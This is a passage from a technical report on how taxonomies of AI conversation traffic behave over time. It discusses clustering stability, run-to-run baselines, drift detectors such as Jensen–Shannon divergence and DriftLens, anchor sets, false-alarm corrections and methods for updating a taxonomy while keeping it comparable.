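However, only one run covered all 144 cases. The other three stopped after 47 to 55, so any two of them would have had only about 17 cases in common. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the different cases rather than their order. Zhang and colleagues argue that a shortage of data doesn't explain the divergence, because the complete run had reached 40 subtypes and was still adding more at the end. This continued growth is good evidence that 144 cases were too few for the taxonomy to settle, but it can't show that two complete runs would disagree as much, since there was only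 one.

Requiring names to match also exaggerates the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues checked this by having a language model map each run's subtypes onto the 30 subtypes they use for human annotation. Each run recovered between 15% and 28% of the human subtypes, and the four together recovered about 40%. The combined share would have been at least 73% if the runs had found entirely different subtypes, and between 56% and 68% if each run had found subtypes at random. The actual share is lower than either, so the runs found many of the same kinds of failure and gave them different names.

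In the complete run, the model located errors almost as well as it did with the human taxonomy, but it described them in terms that hardly matched the human ones. It identified the step at which the agent had gone wrong in 25.6% of cases, compared with 29.2% with the human taxonomy, and its diagnosis fell under the right human subtype in only 4.8%, compared with 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues treat the comparison as diagnostic only, because the two sets of cases differ somewhat and another model translated the labels afterwards.

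In a simpler example from Nakashima and colleagues' study, the human taxonomy had a category called "Timeout Issues" and TnT-LLM produced one called "Network Connectivity and Timeout Errors". A strict comparison of names would count one category as lost and another as new, but all three models put the build failure in these two categories.

The CUADebug runs are still unstable under looser matching. No run recovered more than 28% of the human subtypes, and two runs that find the same subtype may not put the same cases in it. The ARI would measure this, because it ignores names and compares only which cases are grouped together. Matching by name can also overstate stability, because a category can keep its name while its contents change. A monitoring team should therefore match categories by their items first, and use the names to explain the result to readers.

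### Stable categories can still be wrong

Categories that come back on every run can seem real, and statisticians have used this idea to choose k, the number of clusters. They cluster many samples for each value of k and keep the value whose results vary least. If the data form four clumps and the algorithm has to make five clusters, it must cut one clump in two, and it may cut a different clump on a different sample.

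Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that this reasoning fails for an algorithm that always finds the lowest possible sum of squares. If exactly one division has the lowest sum, then with enough data the algorithm will settle on it every time, whether or not k is sensible. The results are unstable only when several divisions tie for the lowest sum, usually because the data are symmetrical. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetrical, so Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability is a poor guide to the number of clusters.

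Their simplest example is data spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data have no clusters, but for every k there is one best division, into k equal intervals, so k-means is stable for any k. (The items 1 to 8 in the first section had three tied divisions because eight items don't divide equally into three groups.) Similarly, if conversations lie on a continuous manifold, every run could produce the same taxonomy even though none of its boundaries marks a natural division.

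Another of their examples shows that a small change in the data can make an unstable clustering stable, which is awkward for monitoring. Half the data lie evenly between 0 and 4, the other half lie evenly between 12 and 16, and k is 3. The algorithm has to split one of the two clumps, and both choices are equally good, with centroids at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14. The clump it splits therefore varies from sample to sample. If the upper clump holds slightly more than half of the data, splitting that clump is the only best solution, and the algorithm becomes stable.

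If the lower clump were slightly larger in January and the upper one in June, an algorithm that always found the best solution would cut the lower clump on every January run and the upper clump on every June run. Reruns within each month would agree perfectly, but the ARI between the two months would be about 0.46, even though the only change in the traffic was a slight shift in prevalence.

Von Luxburg, who worked on that proof, later argued that the negative result is largely an artefact of assuming a perfect algorithm. In practice, k-means can stop at an inferior solution, depending on its starting centroids. Theorists have shown that, with a suitable method of choosing those centroids, running k-means with k = 3 on two well-separated clumps splits one clump about half the time and the other clump the rest of the time, even with unlimited data. Instability would then be a real sign that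 k is too large. The proofs cover only simple cases, and *Clustering is Easy When ....What?* (2015) still described theoretical conclusions about stability as mainly negative.

Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that, for the perfect algorithm, the share of data in a narrow strip around the cluster boundaries limits how unstable the result can be. Large differences between runs therefore suggest that boundaries pass through crowded regions, where a small shift moves many items to a different cluster. They also constructed examples of stable clusters whose boundaries pass through crowded regions, so stability doesn't prove that the boundaries fall in natural gaps.

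An algorithm can also be stable because it makes almost no distinctions. Ben-David and colleagues point out that putting every item in one cluster is perfectly stable on any data. GPT-4.1 did this with the shopping sessions, labeling them all "Online Shopping and Purchase". If a second run did the same, the two runs would agree completely, but a reviewer would learn nothing about what the shoppers wanted.

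A taxonomy that puts all 250 sessions in one category also makes some scores misleading. If a second run moved just one session into a separate category, the ARI would drop to 0, the value for unrelated groupings. As *A Split-Merge Framework for Comparing Clusterings* observes, mutual information is also zero whenever one of the clusterings has a single cluster. Variation of information would be only 0.04 bits, which reflects the small change much better.

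### The run-to-run baseline

The run-to-run baseline is the difference between taxonomies that the same pipeline learns from the same data. A difference between two windows is evidence of drift only if it exceeds this baseline. Suppose an operator runs the pipeline five times on January's conversations, and the ten pairs of resulting taxonomies have ARIs between 0.70 and 0.80. If June's taxonomy has an ARI of 0.72 with January's on a common set of items, ordinary variation is enough to explain it, but an ARI of 0.45 would need another explanation.

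The reruns have to include everything that can vary, from the summaries to the names. The operator should also vary the random seed, the number used to generate the starting centroids for k-means. With a fixed seed, k-means produces the same clusters from the same summaries, so the baseline would be close to zero. Fixing the seed is useful for reproducing a published result, but it hides how much the clusters depended on an arbitrary start.

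Repeating the pipeline on identical data doesn't capture the variation that comes from sampling. June's sample would contain different conversations from January's even if people used the model in exactly the same way. Some of the procedures that von Luxburg reviews account for this by clustering two separate samples of the same data and extending each clustering to the other's items. A monitoring team could draw two samples from January's traffic, each as large as its usual monthly sample, learn a taxonomy from each, and compare the taxonomies on a common set of items. The difference between them is a fairer baseline for comparing months than the difference between repeated runs on identical data. If k-means always found a unique best solution, this difference would shrink with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many conversations would halve it. Larger samples don't remove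 the variation that comes from poor starting centroids.

The baseline must also use the same settings as the comparison. Von Luxburg shows that measured instability rises with the number of clusters, even on data with no clusters at all. A baseline from 20 top-level categories therefore doesn't apply to thousands of base clusters, and each level of the tree needs its own. Judgments about single categories also need a baseline. If three of 50 categories disappear between two runs on January's data, three disappearances between January and June are unremarkable.

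Analysts still have to find the cause of any difference larger than the baseline. In the example with two clumps, a slight change in prevalence produced a large difference between perfectly repeatable taxonomies. Replacing the embedding model could also produce a large difference, even if the traffic didn't change.

A difference no larger than the baseline can still be real if it is of a different kind. Suppose reruns on January's data typically move 3 items each way between two categories of 50, which gives a baseline ARI of 0.77. If June's taxonomy splits one category in half, its ARI of 0.75 would look like ordinary variation. But its entropies would be 0 and 0.5 bits, compared with 0.33 in each direction for the reruns. Comparing each entropy with its own baseline would therefore reveal a subdivision that the reruns never produced.

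## How drift is detected in operation

An operator can't reread every conversation to check whether the categories still fit, so automatic detectors have to show where to look. Some measure how far new items have moved from old ones in the embedding space. Others count the items that fit no category, or check whether the software still sorts a fixed collection the same way. Each detector misses some kinds of drift. Most of the evidence on how well detectors work comes from news articles, search queries, support chats and requests for office documents rather than from learned taxonomies of chatbot conversations.

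### Comparing old and new embeddings

One way to compare two windows is to divide the embedding space into regions and count the items in each. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, do this with k-means in a system for Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring software. The system clusters a baseline collection, freezes the centroids and assigns each new item to the nearest one. It then compares the clusters' old shares, p₁ to p_k, with their new shares, o₁ to o_k, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

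$$\text{JS}(P,O)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i o_i\ln\frac{o_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+o_i}{2}$$

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. Dividing it by ln 2 and taking the square root gives the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

In the example with "explain code" and "write code", each category started with 500 items. A frozen rule then put 250 requests about security holes in "write code", which changed the shares from 50% and 50% to 40% and 60%, a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.085. Like a chart of category sizes, the method uses only the shares, so 250 extra requests for ordinary code would have given the same distance. If the security requests had replaced 250 ordinary ones in "write code", the distance would have been zero.

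Most of the experiments by Gupta and colleagues also concern prevalence. They simulated drift in two of their three text collections by changing the mix of known categories, such as the proportion of newsgroup posts about science. The third collection contained product reviews from different years, and nobody knew how much the reviews had changed over time. More clusters made the method more sensitive, but the gains levelled off between 6 and 10 clusters.

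The method has also found a real change in a working system. For two and a half months, a design website compared each day's search queries with a baseline of 500,000 queries. The distance from the baseline rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. Investigators then learned that, in the same week, engineers had changed how the data pipeline software handled such queries.

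DriftLens, which Greco and colleagues built to monitor text, image and audio classifiers, also looks inside the categories. It describes a set of embeddings by its mean, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ, which records how widely the items spread and which coordinates vary together. It then calculates the Fréchet distance between a baseline b and a new window w:

$$\text{FDD}(b,w)=\lVert\mu_b-\mu_w\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_b+\Sigma_w-2\sqrt{\Sigma_b\Sigma_w}\right)$$

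Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When each item is a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. DriftLens calculates one distance for the whole window and one for each label the classifier assigns.

The distance for the whole window changes with prevalence as well as drift, because extra "write code" items pull the overall mean towards that category. The distance for "write code" alone stays at zero as long as the extra items resemble the old ones, and rises when security requests arrive. Comparing the two distances helps distinguish a change in the categories' shares from a change in what they contain.

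Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens on 17 combinations of data and classifier, and it outperformed four standard statistical tests in 15. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on world, business and sports news, then mixed in articles on science and technology. When 5% of the articles in each 500-article window were on the new topic, DriftLens raised an alarm in 83% of windows, while the four statistical tests did so in 1% or fewer. In another, they gave a classifier of landscape photographs pictures of the sea, a category it did not have. The distances rose most for "glacier" and "mountain", probably because the classifier put the sea pictures there, much as a frozen taxonomy assigns a new behaviour to an existing category.

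These results may be better than a monitoring team would get. The researchers balanced the labels in every window without drift, so they didn't test the detector on ordinary changes in prevalence. Their classifiers also had at most ten labels. DriftLens estimates a covariance matrix for each label, which takes at least as many items with that label as the matrix has dimensions. Most tests used 75 dimensions per label, so at that setting a taxonomy with 1,000 equally common categories would need at least 75,000 items in every window.

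Both methods compare new data with a fixed baseline. *HoloAegis* (2026) instead compares two moving averages of the embeddings, one that adapts quickly to recent turns and one that adapts slowly, and raises an alert when their directions differ enough. It works within a single conversation, but an operator could apply the same method to a category over several months. Such a detector would not need a stored baseline, but it could miss slow drift because both averages would move together.

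### Distance from the centroid

A frozen category usually spreads out as it absorbs unfamiliar items, so an operator can also track the average distance between a category's items and its centroid. Pattnayak and colleagues did this for Oracle's support chats. They compared each cluster's average distance, C, with the values from the previous update, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$z=\frac{C-\mu}{\sigma}$$

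The system splits a cluster when its average distance reaches two standard deviations above the earlier mean (a z-score of 2), but only if the clusters in the same service group, such as networking or storage, are also poorly separated overall, with a Davies-Bouldin index above 0.5 or a silhouette score below 0.5. A language model then divides the cluster's contents. For example, one billing cluster covered refunds, invoice errors, failed renewals and discount codes, and the model divided it into three.

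Over 90 days, this rule triggered all 61 splits in a system that started with 614 clusters. Data Services and "Others" accounted for 26 of the splits, or 43%, although they had 30% of the original clusters. Both groups had a Davies-Bouldin index above 0.5 from the start, so the separation condition did not limit their splits at first. Initial separation does not fully explain the pattern, because networking started with the best-separated clusters and still had 7 splits for its 68 clusters, about the same rate as "Others".

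Reviewers manually checked 600 cases in which a language model had sorted a customer's concern into one of seven service groups. They found 46 mistakes, 27 of them in the same two groups, Data Services and "Others". These were sorting errors, not drift, and the reviewers blamed vague or overlapping wording. For instance, a request for help with "my pipeline performance" could have belonged in either group. The detector could still report such errors as drift, because misfiled concerns can make a cluster spread out.

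Pattnayak and colleagues did not test the alarms against known cases of drift, so the 61 splits give neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. After each split, a language model writes a short explanation, but the prompt already gives topic drift as the cause, so the model would probably write a plausible account of drift even after a false alarm. The formula is also unclear about whether μ and σ describe one cluster's history or all the clusters in a group. If they describe all the clusters, one that had always been broad could trigger a split without having changed.

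Another weakness is that the average includes every item the cluster has accumulated. Suppose a category has 10,000 old items whose average distance from the centroid is 1. This week it receives 300 more, 200 at a distance of 1 and 100 at a distance of 4. The overall average rises only from 1 to 1.03, but the average for this week's items is 2. Calculating the average separately for each window gives a much earlier warning.

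Even then, the average distance misses some changes. Suppose half of the original "write code" items are Python requests at 9 and half are JavaScript requests at 11, so every item is 1 away from the centroid at 10. The table compares three measures after four possible changes. The first measure uses the shares of both categories, and the other two use only the items in "write code".

| Change in "write code" | Jensen–Shannon distance | Fréchet distance | Average distance from old centroid |
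|---|---|---|---|
| 250 more ordinary requests | 0.085 | 0 | 1 |
| 250 security requests added | 0.085 | 2.89 | 2 |
| 250 security requests replace ordinary ones | 0 | 5.26 | 2.5 |
| JavaScript requests replace all the Python ones | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, half of the category's contents have changed, but the average distance is the same because it does not measure direction. The Fréchet distance detects all three changes in contents but not the change in prevalence. None of the measures detects changes in details that the summaries leave out.

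### Unassigned items, anchor sets and re-learning

If the assignment rule can reject items, the operator can track the share it leaves unassigned. This check takes few resources and is fairly sensitive. If a window contains 10,000 items and 5% are normally unassigned, the unassigned count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 22. An increase of 65 would stand out, although it is only 0.65% of the traffic. The same 65 items would be almost impossible to notice if they were spread over 1,000 categories.

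The unassigned share does not count new kinds of items that the system assigns to existing categories. It can also rise without any new behaviour, for example after a switch to a model that returns "none" more often. An operator therefore has to read some unassigned items before concluding that a category is missing.

An anchor set is a fixed collection of items used to check whether the classifier has changed. The operator classifies the items again at intervals and counts how many land in a different category. Because the items stay the same, any difference beyond ordinary variation between runs comes from the pipeline. Suppose two runs on the same day place 30 of 1,000 anchors in different categories. That number would vary by about 5 by chance, so if 60 anchors change category after the provider updates a model, the update has probably affected the classification.

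The best items for the set depend on what the operator wants to detect. Items near category boundaries tend to change category first, so they give an early warning but overstate the effect on typical traffic. A random sample measures that effect better but may contain no examples of rare categories. A team could keep both sets of items and report their results separately.

An anchor set cannot reveal a change in the traffic, and neither can a monthly rerun of Clio's original test. An anchor set also becomes less representative as traffic changes. A set saved in January contains no examples of a behaviour that began in June, so it can't show how a new model classifies that behaviour.

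*Nautilus Compass* (2026) has a similar problem with a different kind of anchor. It compares prompts to an AI agent with stored example texts. According to the paper, a static set of these texts gradually becomes less representative of real users. It therefore adds prompts from alerts that users have marked as right or wrong, and evaluates the old and adapted sets side by side. The operator of a monitoring taxonomy could add a new batch of anchors every few months and keep reporting the old batch separately. If new anchors replaced the old ones, a change in the result could come from the anchors themselves.

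The operator can also learn a new taxonomy from recent items and compare it with the old one, using a measure such as the adjusted Rand index. This can reveal new categories, merged categories and changed boundaries, for which the other detectors provide only indirect evidence, but the operator needs a baseline for how much taxonomies ordinarily vary between runs. The computing cost need not be high. Pattnayak and colleagues estimate that building their first taxonomy from about 90,000 chats cost around $61 in model calls, compared with $1.44 a day for sorting new chats. At that price, five runs to measure ordinary variation would cost about $305.

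### Detecting drift without user text

All of these methods need either the texts or something computed from them, such as embeddings. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Microsoft's office software, where engineers often can't look at what users write. Inside the protected environment, a language model describes each request along a fixed set of dimensions, such as the user's intent, the subject, the tone and the expected length of the answer. Only this description, called a proxy, leaves the environment. In the revised version, the language model fills in 17 of the 21 dimensions, and ordinary software measures the other four, including the language and the number of words.

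The system counts the values of each dimension every day and compares them with a reference using the Jensen–Shannon distance, d. A raw distance is hard to interpret, so the system also shuffles the observed shares among the values 50,000 times and calculates the average distance that results. The alignment score for one dimension is then

$$a=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{d_{\text{shuffled}}}\right)$$

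A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means they match no better than a random reshuffle. The overall score is a weighted average that gives less weight to dimensions that largely repeat one another.

The correction can give a close match an alignment of 0 when the reference shares are equal. If production traffic is split 50–50 and a test set is split 40–60, shuffling the test set can only give 60–40 or leave it as it was. Both splits are equally far from 50–50, so the alignment is 0 even though the two sets differ by only ten points. This should be uncommon, because many dimensions have a few common values and many rare ones.

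In their main experiment, Levit and colleagues compared one week of production traffic from April 2026 with an older, hand-made test set for creating Excel files. The alignment score was only 0.284. They then generated two artificial sets from the production statistics, which scored 0.897 and 0.917. These high scores are unsurprising because the artificial sets were modelled on the same week they were compared with. The low score shows that the old test set was unrepresentative, but its makers had designed it to cover the product's functions rather than to match real traffic. The experiment compared different collections rather than different periods, so it doesn't show that the traffic had drifted. The study also reports no detection rate, delay or false-alarm rate for changes over time.

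The artificial set with the score of 0.897 also shows that the measure can miss unrealistic combinations of dimensions, because it compares one dimension at a time. The set's generator drew each dimension independently, which can produce implausible combinations such as a legal document in a casual tone, yet the score was still high. Suppose half the requests concern law and half concern cooking, and all the legal requests are formal and all the cooking requests informal. If the two subjects swapped tones, the shares for subject and tone would stay the same, and the alignment would be a perfect 1. The system stores counts for pairs of dimensions, so an operator could compare those as well.

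A separate round-trip test checks whether the model that writes requests and the model that classifies them apply the descriptions in the same way. A language model wrote three requests from each of 450 proxies, and the classifier turned every request back into a proxy. The test then measured the distance between the original and reconstructed proxies on a scale from 0 to 1, with more weight on the dimensions that experts considered important.

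At first, the average distance was 0.282 (the running text also gives 0.291), and 31 of the 450 proxies failed to complete the cycle. The three attempts from the same proxy varied much less than the averages for different proxies. The researchers concluded that the models were consistently confusing particular values rather than making random mistakes. They removed some dimensions, merged values that the models couldn't tell apart, split others that were too broad and rewrote definitions. The average distance then fell to 0.158 and the failures to two.

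This shows that the revised descriptions were easier for the models to use consistently, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the same 450 proxies had guided the revision and there was no separate collection to check whether the gain carried over. Merging two values that the models confuse also reduces the distance automatically, because a mistake between them no longer counts. The merged category may be more reliable, but an operator can no longer see a shift between the two original values.

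After the revision, the classifier still tended to label rare emotions such as curiosity and uncertainty as "neutral". If it makes the same mistake on real traffic, an increase in uncertain users could look like an increase in neutral ones.

An operator could repeat the round-trip test with the same proxies and definitions. A higher distance would suggest that the generator or the classifier had changed, so the test would work somewhat like an anchor set that contains no user text. The test doesn't itself detect drift in the traffic, since it uses no new user requests.

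### False alarms across many categories

A detector that works well for one category can raise too many false alarms to be useful across a thousand. If measurements follow a normal distribution, an unchanged category will land more than two standard deviations above or below its mean about 4.55% of the time. Testing 1,000 unchanged categories therefore gives about 46 false alarms in every window. If five other categories have drifted, a reviewer has to find them among about 50 alarms. Counting only increases, as Pattnayak and colleagues do, halves the false alarms to about 23.

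The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk among all the tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in a window at about 5%, the operator tests each of the 1,000 categories at 0.005%. This raises the threshold from 2 standard deviations to 4.06.

Correcting the threshold delays detection. Suppose a category normally receives 400 items per window, with a standard deviation of 20, and a new behaviour adds 10 items in the first window, 20 in the second, and so on. The increase reaches the uncorrected threshold of 40 items in the fourth window, but doesn't reach the corrected threshold of about 81 until the ninth. With weekly windows, that is a delay of five weeks.

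Less strict corrections reduce the delay. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It ranks the categories by strength of evidence, and its threshold relaxes as more of them show clear changes. If 20 of the 1,000 categories pass at the 0.1% level, the threshold is about 3.29 standard deviations, and the growing category passes it in the seventh window.

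An operator can also keep the threshold at 2 but raise an alarm only when a category crosses it in the same direction in two consecutive windows. If the windows vary independently, 1,000 categories will produce about one false alarm per window by chance, and the growing category triggers an alarm in the fifth window. But a holiday or tax deadline can shift many categories together for several windows, so this rule will sometimes produce a burst of alarms.

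DriftLens, a method by Greco and colleagues, sets its thresholds from data rather than assuming a normal distribution. It draws 10,000 random windows from a collection without drift, calculates each window's distance from the baseline, discards the largest 1% and uses the largest remaining distance as the threshold. About 1% of new windows without drift should therefore trigger an alarm. In a test on newsgroup posts, however, DriftLens flagged 16% of the 1,000-post windows that had no drift, probably because the collection used to set the threshold did not capture all the ordinary variation in new posts.

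More data can increase false alarms. On photographs of faces, a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy falsely flagged 25% of unchanged windows of 500 images, 85% of those of 1,000 and 99% of those of 2,000. Large samples make a test sensitive to differences too small to matter, so an alarm is more useful if it also reports the size of the change.

A low number of alarms doesn't mean the alarms are correct, either. Oracle's 614 original clusters and 90 daily updates allowed about 55,000 tests. If these had been independent, a one-sided threshold of 2 would have produced about 1,260 false alarms, around 20 times the number of splits. The separation condition blocked some of them, and an average over everything in a cluster hardly changes from one day to the next. Both reduce the number of alarms whether or not a cluster has drifted.

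### Separating changes in traffic from changes in the pipeline

Once an alarm has passed these checks, the operator has to find its cause. If the pipeline changed between January and June, the most direct test is to run the old and new versions on items from both months. Comparing the two versions on the same items isolates the effect of the software, and comparing the two months under the same version isolates the effect of the traffic.

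Suppose "write code" falls from 40% of items in January to 28% in June, and that repeated runs and samples normally differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The table gives three sets of results that would each produce this fall on the operator's chart.

| Run | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pipeline, January items | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Old pipeline, June items | 39% | 29% | 39% |
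| New pipeline, January items | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| New pipeline, June items | 28% | 28% | 28% |

In case A, the new pipeline gives a lower share than the old one in both months, but neither pipeline shows much difference between January and June, so the software caused the fall. In case B, both pipelines show a large fall and give nearly the same results for each month's items, so a change in the traffic caused it.

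In Case C, the old pipeline shows almost no change in traffic, and the two pipelines agree on January's items but disagree on some of June's. This could happen if security requests had replaced some of the ordinary code requests by June. The old pipeline would have classified them as "write code", keeping that category's share steady, while the new pipeline put them elsewhere. The software update would then have revealed drift that the old categories had hidden. But the new pipeline may instead be misclassifying a new kind of code request, so someone has to read the items on which the two versions disagree.

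Case C depends on how much the gap between the pipelines changes. The gap is 11 points in June and 1 point in the opposite direction in January, a change of 12 points. Such a change varies more than a single gap does. If each gap normally varies by up to 2 points and the variations are independent, the change can vary by about 2.8 points, which is still far below 12.

The same test works for re-learned taxonomies, except that the four runs produce four taxonomies instead of four shares. The operator sorts the same items into each taxonomy and compares the groupings. Two taxonomies count as different only if their agreement falls below the run-to-run baseline. For comparisons between months, that baseline has to include sampling variation.

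For the design website, this test would probably have identified the cause directly. Running the earlier non-English queries through the altered pipeline should have reproduced the rise, and running the later queries through the original pipeline should have removed it. The test would have required the raw queries, since saved embeddings would already include the effect of the change.

The operator can run the test only while both versions of the pipeline still work, so the best time is just before the switch. Changing one component at a time also helps. If the summarizing, embedding and naming models all change together, separating their effects takes eight versions of the pipeline instead of two. Even if the test clearly shows that the traffic changed, it doesn't show whether the users or the monitored model changed. To check the model, the operator can send the same prompts to its old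 and new versions and compare how the pipeline classifies the answers.

### When old data cannot be kept

Privacy rules may require the operator to delete January's conversations before June. The operator can still keep the old pipeline's counts for January and run both pipelines on June's conversations, but cannot run the new pipeline on January's.

Without that run, cases A and C look identical, with 40%, 39% and 28% in the three remaining rows. The operator can't tell whether the new software would have lowered the share all along or responds only to something new in June's traffic. The operator also can't recalculate the January figure with the new pipeline, so the break in the chart is permanent. Case B is still recognizable because the old pipeline is enough to show the fall.

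Deletion also prevents later checks on the old taxonomy. Once January's items are gone, a reviewer can't reread them to find out what a category used to contain, and the operator can't repeat the runs that would establish January's baseline. Both must be done before the deletion deadline. If the operator plans to replace a model soon, it can run the new version on the old items before deleting them and keep the results.

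Some statistics may remain available when the texts do not. DriftLens needs only the mean and covariance of the old embeddings, the dimension-reduction settings and the alarm thresholds. With 75 dimensions, the mean and covariance come to 2,925 distinct numbers per category. Fiddler's method needs the centroids and shares. These records are enough to compare new traffic with old as long as the embedding model stays the same, because the operator could not recalculate the old statistics for a new model without the texts.

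Written descriptions like those at Microsoft don't depend on an embedding model, but they cover only what someone thought to ask about. If nobody recorded in January whether a request involved security holes, that can't be recovered from the counts in June. Levit and colleagues' generator is a partial substitute because it can write artificial requests that match January's counts. The operator could save these and run them through both the old and new pipelines. In a test with 100 human and 100 artificial requests, a language model given no hints told them apart only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. With a list of typical signs of artificial text, it reached 65%. But even convincing artificial requests can reproduce only the properties in the stored counts, so they may lack the detail that the new pipeline treats differently.

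## How a taxonomy can be updated without losing comparability

Freezing a taxonomy keeps its counts comparable over time, but its categories fit new data less well. Re-learning the taxonomy restores the fit, but then counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly on any chart. Update methods differ in what they keep constant.

| Strategy | What stays comparable | What suffers |
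|---|---|---|
| Freeze the categories | All counts, under one rule | Fit to new behaviour |
| Re-learn them in each window | Nothing without further work | Every time series |
| Re-learn them with a penalty for change | Neighbouring windows, roughly | Windows far apart |
| Publish numbered versions | Any windows sorted into the same version | Cost, and the need to keep old items |
| Edit the existing tree | Categories that the edits leave alone | Counts close to an edit |
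| Sort items into an outside list | Counts for the categories on the list | Distinctions that the list lacks |

### A weighted compromise

Chakrabarti, Kumar and Tomkins (2006), in *Evolutionary clustering*, give the conflict a formal statement. They want clusters that stay faithful to the current data and that also do not shift dramatically from one time step to the next, and they note that these aims can conflict. In a patent on the method, Chakrabarti, Ravikumar and Tomkins (2007) describe a snapshot cost for poor fit to the current data and a history cost for distance from the previous clusters. The algorithm minimizes a combination of the two:

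$$\text{total cost}=\text{snapshot cost}+w\cdot\text{history cost}$$

The weight w determines how much the past counts. In k-means, the snapshot cost can be the usual sum of squared distances, and the history cost can be the squared distance between each centroid and its predecessor. If a group has n items with average m, and its old centroid was c_old, the cheapest new centroid is

$$c=\frac{n\,m+w\,c_{\text{old}}}{n+w}$$

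In the example with numbers on a line, the middle group had its centroid at 12 in the first window. In the second window its items were 14, 15 and 16, while the groups on either side stayed the same.

| Weight on the past | Middle centroid | Sum of squares, all groups | Boundary with the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (re-learned) | 15 | 4.5 | 18.25 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 11.25 | 17.5 |
| Very large (frozen) | 12 | 31.5 | 16.75 |

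A weight of 3 halves the movement of the centroid. This is useful if the second window was unusual, such as a holiday week, because the centroid then has less distance to move back. If the change is permanent, the centroid keeps moving. With the same items in every later window, it goes from 13.5 to 14.25 and then to 14.63. An item at 18 belongs to the top group in the first two of these windows and to the middle group in the third, although the traffic was identical in all three.

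The penalty has therefore replaced a sudden break with gradual drift, like that of centroids that follow the data. An analyst can mark a sudden break on a chart and treat the two sides separately, but gradual drift gives no single date at which to split the series. The method also needs the old and new centroids to share an embedding space, so it doesn't work when the embedding model changes.

### Keeping every version

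Dar's system, Taxi, keeps the old categories readable when an operator introduces new ones. Nobody can alter a published taxonomy. To change the categories, the operator copies the published tree into a draft, edits the draft and publishes it as a new version. Taxi then sorts every stored step of every agent run into the new categories, so the new version starts with a complete history.

The database stores each step's category separately for each version of the taxonomy, so an analyst can take any two versions and count how many steps each old category shares with each new one. These counts provide a crosswalk, a table that converts figures from one set of categories into another. The analyst needs the crosswalk because the database has no field that links a category to its predecessor.

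The old series ends when the new version comes out, unless the operator also sorts new steps into the old version. This extra sorting takes little compute if the old version assigns steps by centroids or text patterns, because the system has already saved the embeddings and the text. But if a model assigns steps by reading the category descriptions, every step needs another model call.

Dar demonstrates the benefit on 87,140 steps by four agents checking security warnings in software. One taxonomy grouped the steps mainly by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data through a program. Another grouped many of the same steps by the subject of the code. With one repository excluded for doubtful labels, the second taxonomy showed that all four agents were right only about a quarter of the time on certain warnings about front-end code and network security, but almost 90% of the time on third-party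 and non-production code. An operator who thinks of such a grouping months later can still apply it to any runs still in the database.

Versioning preserves the evidence for a comparison, but it doesn't make the categories in two versions equivalent. Even merging two categories can move items to a third. When an operator merges two categories, Taxi gives the new one the average of their centroids, weighted by size. In the number example, merging the groups at 2 and 12, with three items each, puts the new centroid at 7. The boundary with the top group drops from 16.75 to 14.25, so items 15 and 16 in the second window move to the top group. The merged category then holds four items, while the two old categories together held six. To avoid this shift, an operator can keep both centroids and add the two categories' counts.

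### Editing the tree window by window

Making small edits to a taxonomy causes fewer breaks in comparability than replacing it. Oracle's support system split clusters that had spread out and left the others unchanged. *EvoTaxo* describes a system that starts from a taxonomy written by a language model and revises it as Reddit posts arrive.

For each post, the model proposes one of five actions. It can place the post in an existing category, skip it as uninformative, add a subcategory, add a new topic with a subcategory, or revise a category's definition. Each definition lists signs that a post does or doesn't belong in the category. The system carries out the first two actions immediately and holds the other three, which change the taxonomy, until the end of the window.

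HDBSCAN then groups similar proposals, and a group needs at least ten of them to count. The system does this once by meaning alone, and once with a distance that also takes account of time:

$$d=(1-\lambda)\,d_{\text{meaning}}+\lambda\,\frac{|t_1-t_2|}{t_{\max}-t_{\min}}$$

t₁ and t₂ are the dates of the two posts, and the denominator is the time between the earliest and latest posts behind the proposals being compared. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so two proposals that are 0.2 apart in meaning are 0.1 apart overall if their posts appeared at the same moment and 0.6 apart if they appeared at opposite ends of the period. This helps a brief burst of posts about one event form its own group.

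A language model reviews each group and either turns it into an edit or defers it. A second review covers all the edits together and removes duplicates and conflicts. Proposals without enough support wait for a later window, so a single strange post can't change the taxonomy.

The researchers tested this on posts that a filter had classed as exchanges of views. A forum about opiates provided 15,846 posts from 2015 to 2024, grouped into yearly windows, and 8,582 posts from 2022 to 2024, grouped into quarterly windows. A forum about raids by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, provided 18,394 posts from February 2025 to February 2026, grouped into monthly windows. In June 2025, during a surge of protests, the system added subcategories for safety planning, community defence and local opposition. By January 2026, it was adding subcategories for hiring controversies and oversight by Congress.

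A separate model measured fit by scoring each post against the names of all the lowest-level categories and an extra option, "others". The unclassified rate is the share of posts for which "others" scored highest. The researchers also calculated the entropy of the remaining scores, scaled so that 0 means certainty about one category and 1 means an even spread over all of them. They then removed parts of the system and repeated the test on the ten-year collection.

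| System | Lowest-level categories | Entropy | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19 | 0.79 | 22% |
| Without stored definitions | 8 | 0.82 | 28% |
| Without time in the grouping | 8 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Without the second review | 54 | 0.92 | 17% |

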